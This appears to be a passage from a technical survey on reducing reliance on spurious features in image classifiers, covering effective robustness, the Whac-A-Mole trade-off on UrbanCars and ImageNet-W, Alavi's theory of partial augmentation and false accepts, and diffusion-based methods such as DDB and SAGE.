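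Algorithms that remove differences between cameras were also above the line, although most scored lower at new cameras than the unaugmented model. CDAN, for example, had a macro F1 of 28.6, compared with 30.2 for the unaugmented model. Taori and colleagues anticipated this problem and recommend also reporting relative robustness, the change in accuracy under distribution shift that a method causes. They consider a method useful only if its effective and relative robustness are both positive.

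A theoretical result by Miller and colleagues suggests why targeted augmentation can lift a model above the line. In their simplified setting, models fall on the line if they are independent of the direction in which the data shifts. An augmentation designed for a known difference between cameras gives the model information about that direction.

Effective robustness can't be calculated in this way for Camelyon17, where Miller and colleagues found no precise trend. Models with 95% accuracy at familiar hospitals had accuracies from about 50% (chance level) to 95% at a new one. BirdCalls has no fitted line either, so Gao and colleagues demonstrated effective robustness only on iWildCam.

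Later work also found problems with the measure. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) shows that wrong labels combined with irrelevant features can break the trend or reverse it, so that models with higher standard accuracy do worse after the shift. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) finds that the result depends on which data counts as familiar. CLIP's apparent effective robustness without fine-tuning disappears when it is measured on several familiar test sets instead of one. The measure is therefore most useful for comparing models with the same training data.

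### Adding unlabelled data

Gao and colleagues' method uses no information about the particular places where the model will be used. *Connect Later* (Qu and Xie, 2024) uses unlabelled pictures from those places. It first pretrains a network to give similar features to two generically altered versions of the same picture, then fine-tunes it on labelled pictures with targeted augmentation.

| Training | iWildCam, macro F1 | Camelyon17, accuracy |
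|---|---|---|
| Standard | 30.4 | 65.2% |
| Targeted augmentation only | 36.1 | 90.5% |
| Pretraining only | 31.2 | 91.4% |
| Both | 36.9 | 94.9% |

On Camelyon17, pretraining alone did as well as stain colour jitter, and it didn't require knowing that colour was the problem. On iWildCam, pretraining barely helped. Combining the two methods clearly improved the Camelyon17 result, but the iWildCam improvement from 36.1 to 36.9 is within the margin of error.

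Qu and Xie attribute the difference between the datasets to which pictures look alike after generic alterations. In theory, pretraining transfers well if pictures that differ in only class or only place are easier to confuse than pictures that differ in both. They estimated how easily pictures are confused from the error rates of classifiers trained to tell such groups apart. Camelyon17 met the condition, but iWildCam narrowly violated it, with an error rate of 7.1% for different species at the same camera and 7.6% for different species at different cameras. With margins this small, the explanation is plausible but not firmly established.

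They also give a general procedure for designing an augmentation. The designer chooses a feature *z* that differs between training and use, estimates which new values *z′* to expect, and finds a way to change *z* to *z′* in an example *x*. The probability of producing a particular altered example *x′* is then

$$A(x' \mid x) = \sum_{z'} T(x' \mid x, z')\; \hat{p}(z' \mid z)$$

where *T* makes the change and $\hat{p}$ is the estimated distribution of new values.

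Qu and Xie's astronomy example shows why the choice of new values matters. Astronomers have labels mostly for bright, nearby objects, but want to classify distant ones too. Light from more distant objects is stretched more on its way to Earth, which gives them a higher redshift. Qu and Xie recalculated how each labelled object would look at another redshift, mostly a higher one. An object with a redshift of 0.2, for example, got a new value between 0.19 and 0.8. This augmentation makes the training data more like the objects the model has to classify, rather than making redshift uninformative. Accuracy on the full range of objects was 61.3% with standard training, 67.5% with this augmentation, 67.8% with pretraining and 79.9% with both.

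### Augmenting without knowing the dataset

Copying an animal requires a mask of its outline, and stain colour jitter requires knowledge of dyes. *Improving Out-of-Domain Robustness with Targeted Augmentation in Frequency and Pixel Spaces* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method called Frequency-Pixel Connect that needs neither.

It relies on the Fourier transform, which describes a picture as a sum of wave patterns. The amplitude of each wave is its strength, and the phase is its position. Amplitudes mostly capture general appearance, such as colour and contrast, while phases capture shapes. The method takes a labelled picture $x_1$ and a picture $x_2$ from another place, and mixes their amplitudes within a randomly chosen range of frequencies:

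$$\hat{A} = (1-\lambda)\,A(x_1) + \lambda\, A(x_2)$$

It then rebuilds a picture $\hat{x}_f$ from the mixed amplitudes and the phases of $x_1$. Because strong mixing can leave visible flaws, the method blends in some of the original pixels from both pictures:

$$\hat{x} = (1-\lambda_2)\,\hat{x}_f + \lambda_2\big[(1-\lambda_1)\,x_1 + \lambda_1 x_2\big]$$

The result keeps the label of $x_1$. If $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are both 0.5, the pixels of $x_2$ have a weight of one quarter in the blended image.

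Wang and colleagues started from pretrained networks, as Qu and Xie did, and measured the contribution of each part at new places:

| Fine-tuning | iWildCam, macro F1 | Camelyon17, accuracy | BirdCalls, macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mixing | 31.2 | 91.4% | 30.1 |
| Pixels only | 29.1 | 69.8% | 32.4 |
| Amplitudes only | 34.2 | 95.3% | 35.1 |
| Both | 36.3 | 96.3% | 38.3 |

Mixing amplitudes provided most of the gain. Blending pixels alone hurt performance on two of the three datasets, but adding it to amplitude mixing helped on all three. On a fourth dataset, where the training and test images show galaxies from different telescopes, accuracy rose from 49.5% to 62.3%. The images mixed into the training data for that test came from the unlabelled test set.

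The paper's claim that the method outperforms augmentations designed for particular datasets holds on Camelyon17, where the method reached 96.3% and Qu and Xie reached 94.9%, but not on iWildCam, where its 36.3 is slightly below Gao and colleagues' 36.5 and Qu and Xie's 36.9. On BirdCalls, its lead over Gao and colleagues' 37.8 is smaller than the standard error of their result. The comparison with RandAugment, which reached about 75% on Camelyon17, is also misleading because pretraining alone accounts for most of the difference.

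Even so, the method comes impressively close to hand-designed augmentations without masks or expert knowledge. Instead of using knowledge of the dataset, it assumes that spurious features lie mainly in the amplitudes. That assumption suits stain colour and lighting, but it would probably work less well where colour identifies the object, as it does for some birds. The method also doesn't try to choose pictures from similar habitats. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the method's success depends on tuning $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$.

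### The benchmarks in 2026

Researchers still use iWildCam and Camelyon17, and a standard network trained on Camelyon17 still loses accuracy at new hospitals. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) trained a DenseNet-121 on it with random flips as the only augmentation. The network scored 96.6% at familiar hospitals, but 78.7% and 67.3% at two new ones. *Pseudo-Labeling for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation with Kernel GLMs* (2026) reports that the difference between hospitals persists even with strong pretrained features. In its experiment, choosing a model by ordinary validation gave 53.1% accuracy at the new hospital, while validating with estimated labels for that hospital's images gave 73.2%.

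Many recent scores can't be ranked against the earlier ones because the models differ in pretraining. *Scalable Bayesian Gaussian Process Classification for Cancer Histopathology* (2026) uses features from a network pretrained elsewhere and states that its Camelyon17 results are not meant for the standard leaderboard. On iWildCam, where CLIP did poorly without fine-tuning, *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) reports the best macro F1 at new cameras among several ways of fine-tuning it. *Learning domain-invariant features through channel-level sparsification for Out-Of Distribution Generalization* (2026) trains from scratch on both datasets to avoid any influence from pretraining.

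*Stylizing ViT* (2026) describes an augmentation that transfers the visual style of one medical image to another while keeping the anatomy, and tests it on Camelyon17 among other datasets. *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling* (2026) addresses the case where nobody knows whether the differences between hospitals affect the correct label. Its method models those differences explicitly instead of trying to remove them. In a comparison where every method used the same small network, it had the highest accuracy at new Camelyon17 hospitals.

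## What happens when only some of the biases are treated?

Most of the experiments so far targeted one bias. Real training sets often have several, and removing one can make a model rely more on another. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, named this problem after the arcade game in which hitting one mole makes another pop up. They measured it on a dataset deliberately built with two biases and on ImageNet, where they discovered an unintended one.

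### Cars with two misleading cues

Li and colleagues built the first dataset, UrbanCars, by pasting a car and a second object onto a background. The task is to tell city cars, such as sedans and hatchbacks, from country cars, such as trucks and vans. In the training set, 95% of the cars have a matching background, such as an alley for a city car or a forest road for a country car. Independently, 95% have a matching object, such as a fire hydrant for a city car or a cow for a country car.

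| Background | Object | Share of training images |
|---|---|---|
| Matches | Matches | 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% |
| Misleads | Matches | 0.05 × 0.95 = 4.75% |
| Matches | Misleads | 0.95 × 0.05 = 4.75% |
| Misleads | Misleads | 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% |

Worst-group accuracy usually comes from the last row, so it can miss a method that repairs one cue and worsens the other. Li and colleagues therefore report three gaps. Each is the accuracy on pictures with particular misleading cues, minus in-distribution accuracy:

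$$\text{Gap}_{\text{BG}} = \mathrm{Acc}(\text{only background misleads}) - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{in-dist}}$$

The object gap covers pictures where only the object is misleading, and the combined gap covers pictures where the object and the other cue are both misleading. A gap of zero is best.

| Method | In-distribution accuracy | Background gap | Object gap | Combined gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 97.6% | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
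| CF+F (a targeted augmentation) | 96.8% | −16.0 | +0.4 | −19.4 |
| JTT, first model trained for 1 pass | 95.9% | −8.1 | −13.3 | −40.1 |
| JTT, first model trained for 2 passes | 94.6% | −23.3 | −5.3 | −52.1 |
| GroupDRO, background labels only | 96.0% | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| GroupDRO, object labels only | 95.7% | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| GroupDRO, both labels | 91.6% | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |

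With standard training, the network still classified 82.3% of the cars correctly when only the background misled it, because the object usually pointed to the right answer. When both cues misled it, accuracy fell to 28.4%.

The methods that had labels for only one cue give the clearest evidence of a trade-off. With background labels, GroupDRO reduced the background gap to 4.2 points but more than doubled the object gap. With object labels, it reduced the object gap but widened the background gap. Subgroup balancing did even worse, with the background gap growing to 60.2 points when Li and colleagues balanced the objects alone.

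JTT's result depended on when its first model stopped training. After one pass, that model's answers agreed with the background in 82.6% of validation pictures and with the object in 60.6% (chance is 50%). Its mistakes were therefore mostly on pictures whose background suggested the wrong answer, and JTT corrected the background bias but widened the gap for the object. After two passes, both figures were about 71%, and JTT corrected the object bias but widened the gap for the background.

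CF+F is the only targeted augmentation in this comparison apart from Li and colleagues' own method. It eliminated the object gap, and the background gap grew by only 0.7 points, which could be due to chance.

### A watermark in ImageNet

Li and colleagues noticed that many ImageNet training pictures of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle, often naming a carton factory. None of the carton pictures in the validation set has one. To test whether models use this cue, they made ImageNet-W by adding a transparent watermark to every validation picture. The accuracy of ResNet-50, a widely used image network, fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, and the average drop across the models they tested was 10.7 points. CLIP, whose training data also contained watermarked cartons, lost 3.6 to 4.9 points.

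ResNet-50's accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points, so the watermark clearly acts as a sign of a carton. This association may not explain the whole drop in overall accuracy, though, because the average probability ResNet-50 gave to "carton" rose by only 7.6 points. The characters may also have hidden parts of the objects.

The researchers tested three augmentations, each aimed at one bias. Watermark augmentation adds watermarks at random, texture augmentation repaints pictures in other styles, and background augmentation replaces the backgrounds. They retrained only the last layer of a ResNet-50. The watermark gap below is the change in accuracy when a watermark is added. The carton gap is the same change for cartons alone, where a smaller rise is better. The texture gap is the difference in accuracy between repainted and ordinary pictures, and the background gap is the accuracy lost when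 an object's background comes from a random class instead of its own.

| Training of the last layer | Ordinary accuracy | Watermark gap | Carton gap | Texture gap | Background gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.39% | −25.40 | +30 | −69.43 | −5.19 |
| Watermark augmentation | 76.32% | −5.78 | +14 | −69.31 | −5.34 |
| Texture augmentation | 75.94% | −25.93 | +36 | −63.99 | −5.66 |
| Background augmentation | 76.03% | −25.01 | +36 | −68.41 | −4.67 |
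| Last-layer ensemble | 76.25% | −6.18 | +10 | −61.00 | −3.82 |

Each augmentation reduced the bias it was designed for. Li and colleagues conclude that each also made another bias worse, but these side effects are tiny. Watermark augmentation widened the background gap by 0.15 points, and texture augmentation by 0.47. The carton gap rose from 30 to 36 points, but this amounts to only three pictures because ImageNet has just 50 validation pictures of cartons. Background augmentation slightly improved the overall watermark gap and the texture gap. Texture augmentation could plausibly increase reliance on watermarks, because repainting a picture can leave the characters as visible as before or make them stand out more. Still, the UrbanCars results are much stronger evidence of a trade-off.

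Li and colleagues' own remedy, the last-layer ensemble, has one last layer for each augmentation and another for unaltered pictures, all using the same features. A separate classifier estimates which augmentation a new picture most resembles, and that estimate determines the weight of each last layer's output. The ensemble improved on standard training for every bias in the table. On UrbanCars, its three gaps were only 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points.

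Part of this success comes from treating every bias. A single last layer trained on all three augmentations reduced the watermark gap almost as much, to 6.71 points, but its texture gap was 66.81 points, about six points larger than the ensemble's. Both methods require knowing all the biases beforehand.

### Why removing one cue can break a subgroup

Alavi explains the trade-off mathematically, using a model of a simple classifier that adds up the evidence from several cues. One cue, called the core, is genuine, and the others are spurious.

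Let *u* be the share of training pictures in which a cue points to the correct label. The cue's salience is

$$s = \log\frac{u}{1-u}$$

A cue's salience is the log of the odds that it is right, so a cue that is right 95% of the time has a salience of log 19, or 2.94, and one that is right half the time has a salience of zero. If the cues are independent once the label is known, the best classifier scores a label by adding the saliences of the cues that favour it and subtracting those of the cues against it.

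Targeted augmentation turns a spurious cue into a coin toss, which removes it from the sum. For a picture whose core cue is right, the margin in favour of the correct label is then

$$M = s_{\text{core}} + \sum_{\substack{\text{untreated,}\\ \text{agreeing}}} s_j \;-\! \sum_{\substack{\text{untreated,}\\ \text{misleading}}} s_j$$

The classifier gets the picture right when *M* is positive.

Suppose the cow-and-camel photographs also have a watermark, which appears on 85% of the camel pictures and 15% of the cow pictures. The animal's visible features identify it correctly in 90% of pictures, and the background does so in 95%. The saliences are 2.20 for the animal, 2.94 for the background and 1.73 for the watermark. These are the margins:

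| Misleading cues | Nothing treated | Only watermark treated | Only background treated | Both treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.88 | 5.14 | 3.93 | 2.20 |
| Background | 0.99 | −0.75 | 3.93 | 2.20 |
| Watermark | 3.41 | 5.14 | 0.46 | 2.20 |
| Both | −2.48 | −0.75 | 0.46 | 2.20 |

Before treatment, the classifier correctly identifies a watermarked camel on grass. The background favours "cow", but the animal and the watermark together outweigh it, with a margin of 0.99. Treating only the watermark removes its accidental support for "camel", and the margin falls to −0.75. The classifier now gets these camels wrong, and the treatment doesn't correct any subgroup it already got wrong, including camels on grass without a watermark.

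Treating only the background works much better. Every margin is then positive, even though the watermark is still a biased cue. In general, every subgroup has a positive margin once the core's salience exceeds the combined salience of the untreated cues. If all edits take the same effort, treating the most salient cues first achieves this with the least effort.

The worst subgroup's accuracy can't fall in this model, even when another subgroup's does. Treating the watermark gives camels on grass the same margin whether or not the image has one. That margin is halfway between the old margins of 0.99 and −2.48, so neither subgroup ends up below the old minimum. But the guarantee is weak, because a subgroup with zero accuracy may stay at zero while others get worse.

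In simulations that matched the theory's assumptions, Alavi tested the rule on 19,200 combinations of treated cue and subgroup, and it correctly predicted whether accuracy would rise, fall or stay the same in 99.4% of them. One assumption is that the treated cue is randomised in every training picture. When only half the pictures were edited, the classifier kept using the treated cue, and only 35% of the predicted losses occurred. Randomly inserting frames into skin photographs is also only a partial treatment, because it never removes a real frame.

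### How many false accepts are too many?

An edit meant to replace the grass behind a cow might also turn the cow into a camel. If the picture passes the quality check with the label "cow", it is a false accept, and training on it teaches the classifier to associate camel features with that label.

If a share δ of the training pictures are false accepts, the core's reliability falls from *p* to

$$p_\delta = p(1-\delta) + (1-p)\delta$$

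All subgroups stay correct as long as the core still outweighs the untreated cues. Alavi derives the limit

$$\delta^* = \frac{p - \sigma(R)}{2p-1}$$

where *R* is the combined salience of the untreated cues, and σ converts it back into a probability.

In the example, treating only the background puts the limit on the rate of false accepts at (0.90 − 0.85) / 0.80, or 6.25%. At that rate, the animal's features agree with the label in exactly 85% of the training pictures, so they are no more reliable than the watermark. Treating both cues raises the limit to (0.90 − 0.50) / 0.80, or 50%, because the animal's features then only have to be more reliable than chance. If only the watermark is treated, no rate of false accepts is low enough, because one subgroup fails even when there are none.

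A false accept is more dangerous when the core and the untreated cues all match the label perfectly and training continues until the classifier fits every example. In one simulation, a single false accept among 1,000 examples reduced worst-group accuracy to zero after 873 training steps. Suppose every camel picture has a watermark and no cow picture does. If an edit turns a cow into a camel and is wrongly accepted, the edited picture has camel features, no watermark and the label "cow". It matches a real camel without a watermark in every cue the classifier still uses, so a classifier that fits the edited picture must get the real camel wrong. Strong enough regularisation restored some tolerance of false accepts.

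### Waterbirds with a watermark

To test the theory on photographs, Alavi added a "PHOTOSTOCK" watermark to a new version of Waterbirds. The background matched the bird in 95% of training pictures, and the watermark matched it in 90%. Alavi composed each picture from separate layers, so the edits could change the background or watermark without altering the bird. The table shows a ResNet-50's accuracy, averaged over five runs.

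| Treated cue | Only background misleads | Only watermark misleads | Worst subgroup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 91.9% | 97.3% | 66.5% |
| Background | 99.5% | 93.5% | 93.4% |
| Watermark | 86.2% | 99.5% | 85.8% |
| Both | 98.6% | 98.4% | 98.2% |

Treating the background alone lowered accuracy by 3.8 points where only the watermark misled the network, and treating the watermark alone lowered it by 5.7 points where only the background did, as the theory predicts. But accuracy on the worst subgroup rose by 19 to 27 points, so treating even one cue was well worth it here.

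Alavi then deliberately added false accepts by pasting a bird of the wrong class into some of the training pictures.

| Share of false accepts | Worst subgroup, background treated | Worst subgroup, both treated |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 93.4% | 98.2% |
| 5% | 63.4% | 96.8% |
| 10% | 45.7% | 85.9% |
| 20% | 16.5% | 78.9% |

When only the background was treated, 5% false accepts made the network slightly worse than one trained without augmentation. When both cues were treated, the same 5% lowered the score by only 1.4 points. At 20% false accepts, this second network classified every bird as a landbird, which is correct 78.9% of the time.

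The theory had predicted limits of 10% and 50%, both much too high. Alavi traced the error to unequal classes, as only 21% of the birds are waterbirds. A general tendency to predict landbirds reduces the margin for waterbirds, so fewer false accepts are enough to misclassify them. The corrected limits are 3% and 21%, close to where accuracy collapsed. However, Alavi made the correction after seeing the results, so the agreement is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would have been.

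The training method also mattered. Alavi's usual training, like Goel and colleagues' method, penalises the network for making different predictions on the original and edited versions of a picture. When the edit has changed the bird, that penalty trains the network to ignore the bird. With 10% false accepts and both cues treated, removing the penalty raised worst-group accuracy from 85.9% to 96.9%.

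Even with automatic checks, far more than 10% of accepted edits can be faulty. Alavi tried an image editor that redrew the bird or car in at least three-quarters of its edits. The checking model rejected many of these, but 38% to 81% of the edits it accepted, depending on the dataset, should have been rejected. Preventing the editor from changing the object reduced this share to zero in the same trial.

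### Treating four cues out of eight

The largest loss from partial treatment came in the experiment with cats, dogs and eight added features, where Alavi treated only four of the features. On pictures where only untreated features misled the network, average accuracy fell 42.4 points, from 89.7% to 47.3%. Of the 15 subgroups of this kind, 11 got significantly worse and none improved. The remaining four had just one misleading feature each, which the other untreated features still outweighed.

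Worst-group accuracy was zero before and after the partial treatment, and in-distribution accuracy fell only from 99.9% to 99.2%, so neither of the two usual scores would have revealed the damage. When Alavi treated all eight features, worst-group accuracy rose to 68.6%.

Partial treatment may achieve little when the core feature is weak. In a smaller version with four added features, the network could tell cats from dogs only about 73% of the time from the animals alone, while each added feature matched the correct label 95% of the time. The theory implies that all four added features then need treatment. Average worst-group accuracy was 0.0% with no features treated, 0.1% with one, 0.7% with two, 6.3% with three and 70.9% with all four.

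### Where the linear theory fails

In the four-feature experiment, 97.6% of the significant changes in subgroup accuracy were in the predicted direction, but other predictions failed. The theory predicts that if the only misleading features in a subgroup have already been treated, treating another feature won't affect its accuracy, but these subgroups lost 8.5 points on average, and nearly 25 points when the newly treated feature was the last one. They contained pictures in which the network couldn't recognise the animal and had been relying on the added features to get the right answer. The theory's rule for subgroups doesn't cover such pictures because it assumes that the core cue is right.

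False accepts also lowered worst-group accuracy more gradually than predicted. With all four features treated, accuracy fell from 73.3% to 54.7% as false accepts rose to 30%, with no sharp threshold.

On Waterbirds, the theory correctly predicted the direction of the changes but not their size. Of the 16 changes Alavi measured, 12 were consistently larger than one point, and all 12 were in the predicted direction. But putting the network's average saliences into the formula gives every subgroup a positive margin, which would mean no errors. The real losses came from individual pictures in which the bird was harder to recognise than average. The theory can therefore help predict which subgroups are at risk, but measuring how much accuracy they lose requires testing on those subgroups.

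### Exact edits and generated ones

Alavi turned the theory into a procedure called PEEL (propose, edit, evaluate, learn). It starts with a list of possible edits and keeps those that move the model's margin more than irrelevant edits do. It then checks 50 accepted examples of each edit for false accepts, retrains the model on edited pictures, and repeats until it finds nothing new. MD-PEEL works the same way but gets its candidate edits from the model's mistakes.

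When Alavi skipped the check on the watermarked Waterbirds, wrong birds entered the training set and worst-group accuracy fell from 98.2% to 85.6%. But checking 50 examples is not enough when only some of the biases are treated. Even if all 50 are good, the true rate of false accepts could be as high as 5.8% (at 95% confidence), which is above the corrected limit of about 3% with only the background treated. Ruling out a rate above 3% would take about 100 examples without a single false accept.

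The table compares the worst-group accuracy achieved with two kinds of edits. Exact edits reuse each benchmark's own recipe for composing pictures, while generated edits are made by an image generator. The last column gives the best result among methods that use subgroup labels. Spawrious is a set of dog pictures in which the link between breed and location changes after training.

| Benchmark | Standard training | MD-PEEL, exact edits | MD-PEEL, generated edits | Best with subgroup labels |
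|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds with watermark | 66.5% | 98.0% | 78.9% | 89.6% (DFR) |
| Waterbirds | 74.1% | 93.5% | 80.0% | 92.2% (DFR) |
| UrbanCars | 20.0% | 94.1% | 72.0% | 86.9% (DFR) |
| CelebA | 44.8% | – | 42.8% | 89.9% (DFR) |
| Spawrious, one location per breed | 55.1% | – | 73.2% | 80.1% (GroupDRO) |
| Spawrious, two locations per breed | 34.1% | – | 46.5% | 44.1% (DFR) |

PEEL with a hand-written list of edits scored within half a point of MD-PEEL wherever exact edits existed. On UrbanCars, it left gaps of 0.5 points for the background and 2.1 for the object, and no gap for the two combined. It used a single ordinary network, so an ensemble isn't necessary when the edits cover both cues. In Alavi's tests, JTT again reduced one bias and increased the other. The background gap fell to 1.2 points, while the object gap grew from 10.1 to 16.4.

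Exact edits need images with separate layers, which real photographs don't have, so they show how well the method can work under ideal conditions. Generated edits beat standard training on five of the six benchmarks, but they beat the best method that uses subgroup labels on only one. ShortcutProbe, which retrains the last layer without edits or subgroup labels, did better than generated edits on Waterbirds (85.6%), UrbanCars (88.5%) and CelebA (82.4%), but it didn't improve results on Spawrious.

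The generated edits mostly failed by changing too little. They damaged the bird or car in at most 0.3% of the edited training pictures, but only 14% to 43% of the accepted trial edits on those datasets changed the type of background. None of the runs edited the watermark. A cue that remains after most edits is still largely untreated, so weak edits cause the same problem as a missing augmentation. On CelebA, the only run with usable edits, which had identified beards, reduced worst-group accuracy to 35.0%.

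Larger pretrained networks do better even with standard training. On the watermarked Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy after standard training was 54.7% for a small ResNet-18 and 85.4% for the largest CLIP network that Alavi tested. PEEL with exact edits raised these scores to 97.1% and 99.3%.

UrbanCars remains difficult for methods that have to infer the biases. *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (2026) compares several ways of correcting pretrained models on it. Every method that used a language model to choose which attributes to correct did worse than an untreated linear classifier on all four measures. The paper's own method, which doesn't use augmentation, raised accuracy on the worst combination of cues from 38.7% to 81.2%.

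## Can image generators supply the missing examples?

Pasting a bird onto a new background works because the bird and the background occupy different pixels. A person's sex can't be cut out of a face that way. In CelebA's hair-colour task, the missing examples are blond men, and moving hair from one photograph to another won't make a convincing one. A scanner's imaging style is even harder to separate from the rest of the image, since it affects every pixel. An image generator can in principle redraw the whole picture, but Alavi's generated edits often changed too little, so the main difficulty is controlling what the generator draws.

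### Translating between subgroups

Model Patching, the 2020 method of Goel and colleagues, penalises a classifier for treating a picture and its CycleGAN translations into other subgroups differently. Let $\tilde{x}_z$ be the version of picture *x* for subgroup *z*, *f* the classifier's predicted probabilities, and $\tilde{m}$ the average prediction over all *k* versions. The penalty has two parts:

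$$\mathcal{L}_s = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{z} \mathrm{KL}\big(f(\tilde{x}_z)\,\|\,\tilde{m}\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_t = \mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,\tilde{m}\big)$$

KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. $\mathcal{L}_s$ is large when the classifier makes different predictions for the male and female versions of the same blond person. $\mathcal{L}_t$ keeps the prediction for the original picture close to the average prediction for the generated ones, which discourages the classifier from using any traces the CycleGANs leave.

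Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 89.1%, compared with 83.8% for GroupDRO. In a skin-cancer test, about half the benign lesions and none of the malignant ones had coloured bandages. Goel and colleagues translated only the benign images, and accuracy on malignant lesions rose from 65.6% to 78.9%. Every bandage in the training data was still on a benign lesion, so the new images did not break the correlation. The improvement more likely came from the penalty, which teaches the classifier that a bandage makes no difference.

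An ablation on Waterbirds had a similar result. With the penalty set to its best strength for each method, worst-group accuracy was 89.1% with CycleGAN images and 88.5% with generic augmentations. The generated images made accuracy more equal across subgroups, but raised it by only 0.6 percentage points in the worst one.

### DDB, step by step

Newer methods use diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in many small steps, guided by a text description. Describing the missing subgroup in the text does not reliably produce it. In *Harnessing Diffusion-Generated Synthetic Images for Fair Image Classification*, Basu, Gupta and colleagues (2025) asked Stable Diffusion for a waterbird on land, and more than half the pictures contained water, even when the instructions excluded it.

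Diffusion driven balancing, which Yazdan Parast, Azam and Akhtar introduced in *DDB* (2025), relies less on words. It changes the object and the label but keeps the background, for example by turning a landbird on land into a waterbird on the same land.

The method first learns a token, an artificial word that stands for a class such as waterbirds. It keeps Stable Diffusion fixed and adjusts the token until the prompt "a photo of a [token] bird" helps the model reconstruct 20 to 40 real pictures of that class. These pictures come mainly from rare subgroups, so that the token doesn't also come to mean "water".

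The method next selects the training pictures on which a standard classifier has the lowest loss, since these mostly fit the bias. A segmentation model outlines the object in each one, and Stable Diffusion adds noise only inside the outline. If $z_0$ is the encoded picture, *M* the mask (1 inside the outline, 0 outside), ε random noise and $\bar{\alpha}_t$ the share of the signal that remains at step *t*, then

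$$z_t = (1-M)\odot z_0 + M\odot\left(\sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\,z_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\,\epsilon\right)$$

Removing the noise with the waterbird token as a guide fills the outline with a waterbird.

A filter then discards bad edits, using the original classifier. Its confidence in the old class must fall below its average confidence on that class's training pictures; otherwise the edit probably changed too little. The edited region must also have pushed the classifier towards the new class. To measure this, the method compares the original *x* with the edited picture *x′*:

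$$\rho = \sum_k M_k\,(x'_k - x_k)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f_{\text{new}}\big(x+\alpha(x'-x)\big)}{\partial x_k}\,d\alpha$$

The integral adds up how strongly pixel *k* affects the new class's score as the picture gradually changes from *x* to *x′*. DDB keeps the edit only if ρ exceeds a threshold. It then retrains the classifier on the original pictures and the edits it kept, with an adjustable weight on the edits.

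Using a biased classifier to filter the edits is a weakness because it may misclassify a good image of a waterbird on land as a landbird, so the filter may discard some of the images the classifier most needs. The filter removed 38% of the Waterbirds edits. On MetaShift, a set of cat and dog images whose surroundings differ between training and testing, it removed 75% of the images edited to turn dogs into cats, partly because many of the original dogs were tiny or missing from the picture.

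| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 74.6% | 42.2% | 67.0% |
| DDB without the filter | 91.3% | 81.7% | 80.6% |
| DDB | 93.0% | 85.8% | 81.2% |
| DFR, no generated images | 92.9% | 88.3% | 72.8% |

Most of the gain therefore comes from the edited pictures and their weight in training, while the filter adds between 0.6 and 4.1 points. DFR does equally well on Waterbirds and better on CelebA without generating images, so generating images has a clear advantage only on MetaShift. DDB also lowered average accuracy on CelebA from 96.0% to 87.3%.

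The published Waterbirds score of 93.0% may be optimistic because it is the best of five results. The score was 88.9% without a learned token, and 90.5%, 89.9%, 93.0% and 90.3% with tokens learned from 10, 20, 30 and 40 pictures respectively. The published error margin of 0.1 points comes from repeating only the final retraining, not the token learning or the image generation.

DDB doesn't need subgroup labels for the training set, but it uses them on the validation set to choose its settings.

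### SAGE: clusters instead of known attributes

Luo, Zhao and Liu (2026), in *SAGE*, use no subgroup labels. They represent each training picture with CLIP features and cluster the pictures within each class, assuming that pictures with the same spurious feature tend to fall into the same cluster. They then give each cluster its own token and fine-tune Stable Diffusion to generate a picture from a class name and a cluster token.

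SAGE then generates as many pictures as the training set contains. It first merges similar clusters into groups, because a common kind of picture could otherwise be split into several small clusters and get too much weight. It draws from each group *G* with probability proportional to 1/*N(G)*, where *N(G)* is the number of training pictures in the group. After training a classifier on the real and generated pictures together, SAGE generates a second set with equal numbers from every group and uses it to retrain the last layer, as DFR does with real pictures.

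Worst-group accuracy was 89.5% on Waterbirds, 85.7% on CelebA and 79.1% on MetaShift. The ablations show where this came from:

| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 73.2% | 44.6% | 64.2% |
| Adding ordinary Stable Diffusion pictures | 70.5% | 44.1% | 65.6% |
| Adding SAGE's pictures | 77.5% | 49.8% | 70.3% |
| Only retraining the last layer on generated pictures (best size) | 88.6% | 82.6% | 73.4% |
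| Full method | 89.5% | 85.7% | 79.1% |

On Waterbirds and CelebA, nearly all the gain came from retraining the last layer on a few hundred balanced pictures. This fits Kirichenko and colleagues' finding that standard training already produces good features. On MetaShift, the two parts contributed about equally.

The size of the balanced set affects the result, and it is hard to choose without subgroup labels. On MetaShift, retraining on 44 generated pictures gave 62.6%, slightly worse than no treatment, while retraining on 132 gave 73.4%. Small clusters can reflect unusual poses or lighting instead of a spurious feature. Because SAGE finds its clusters within each class, it has no token for a combination that never occurs in training.

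### Generative randomisation: new backgrounds for the same object

In *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning*, Yadav, Sharma and Yadav (2026) do the reverse of DDB. They keep the object and use a newer diffusion model, FLUX.1-Fill, to draw four new backgrounds around it. For Waterbirds, they generate an ocean, a lake, a mountain and a forest, then paste the original bird back in to undo any damage from the generator.

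If every edit succeeds, half of each bird's new backgrounds are water and half are land. With four new versions for each original, the background matches the bird in (0.95 + 4 × 0.5) / 5, or 59%, of the training pictures, down from 95%.

The classifier first trains without class labels, learning to give similar features to the same bird on different backgrounds and different features to different birds. It then trains with labels, first with equal subgroup weights and then with GroupDRO. This requires subgroup labels on the training set and a list of suitable backgrounds.

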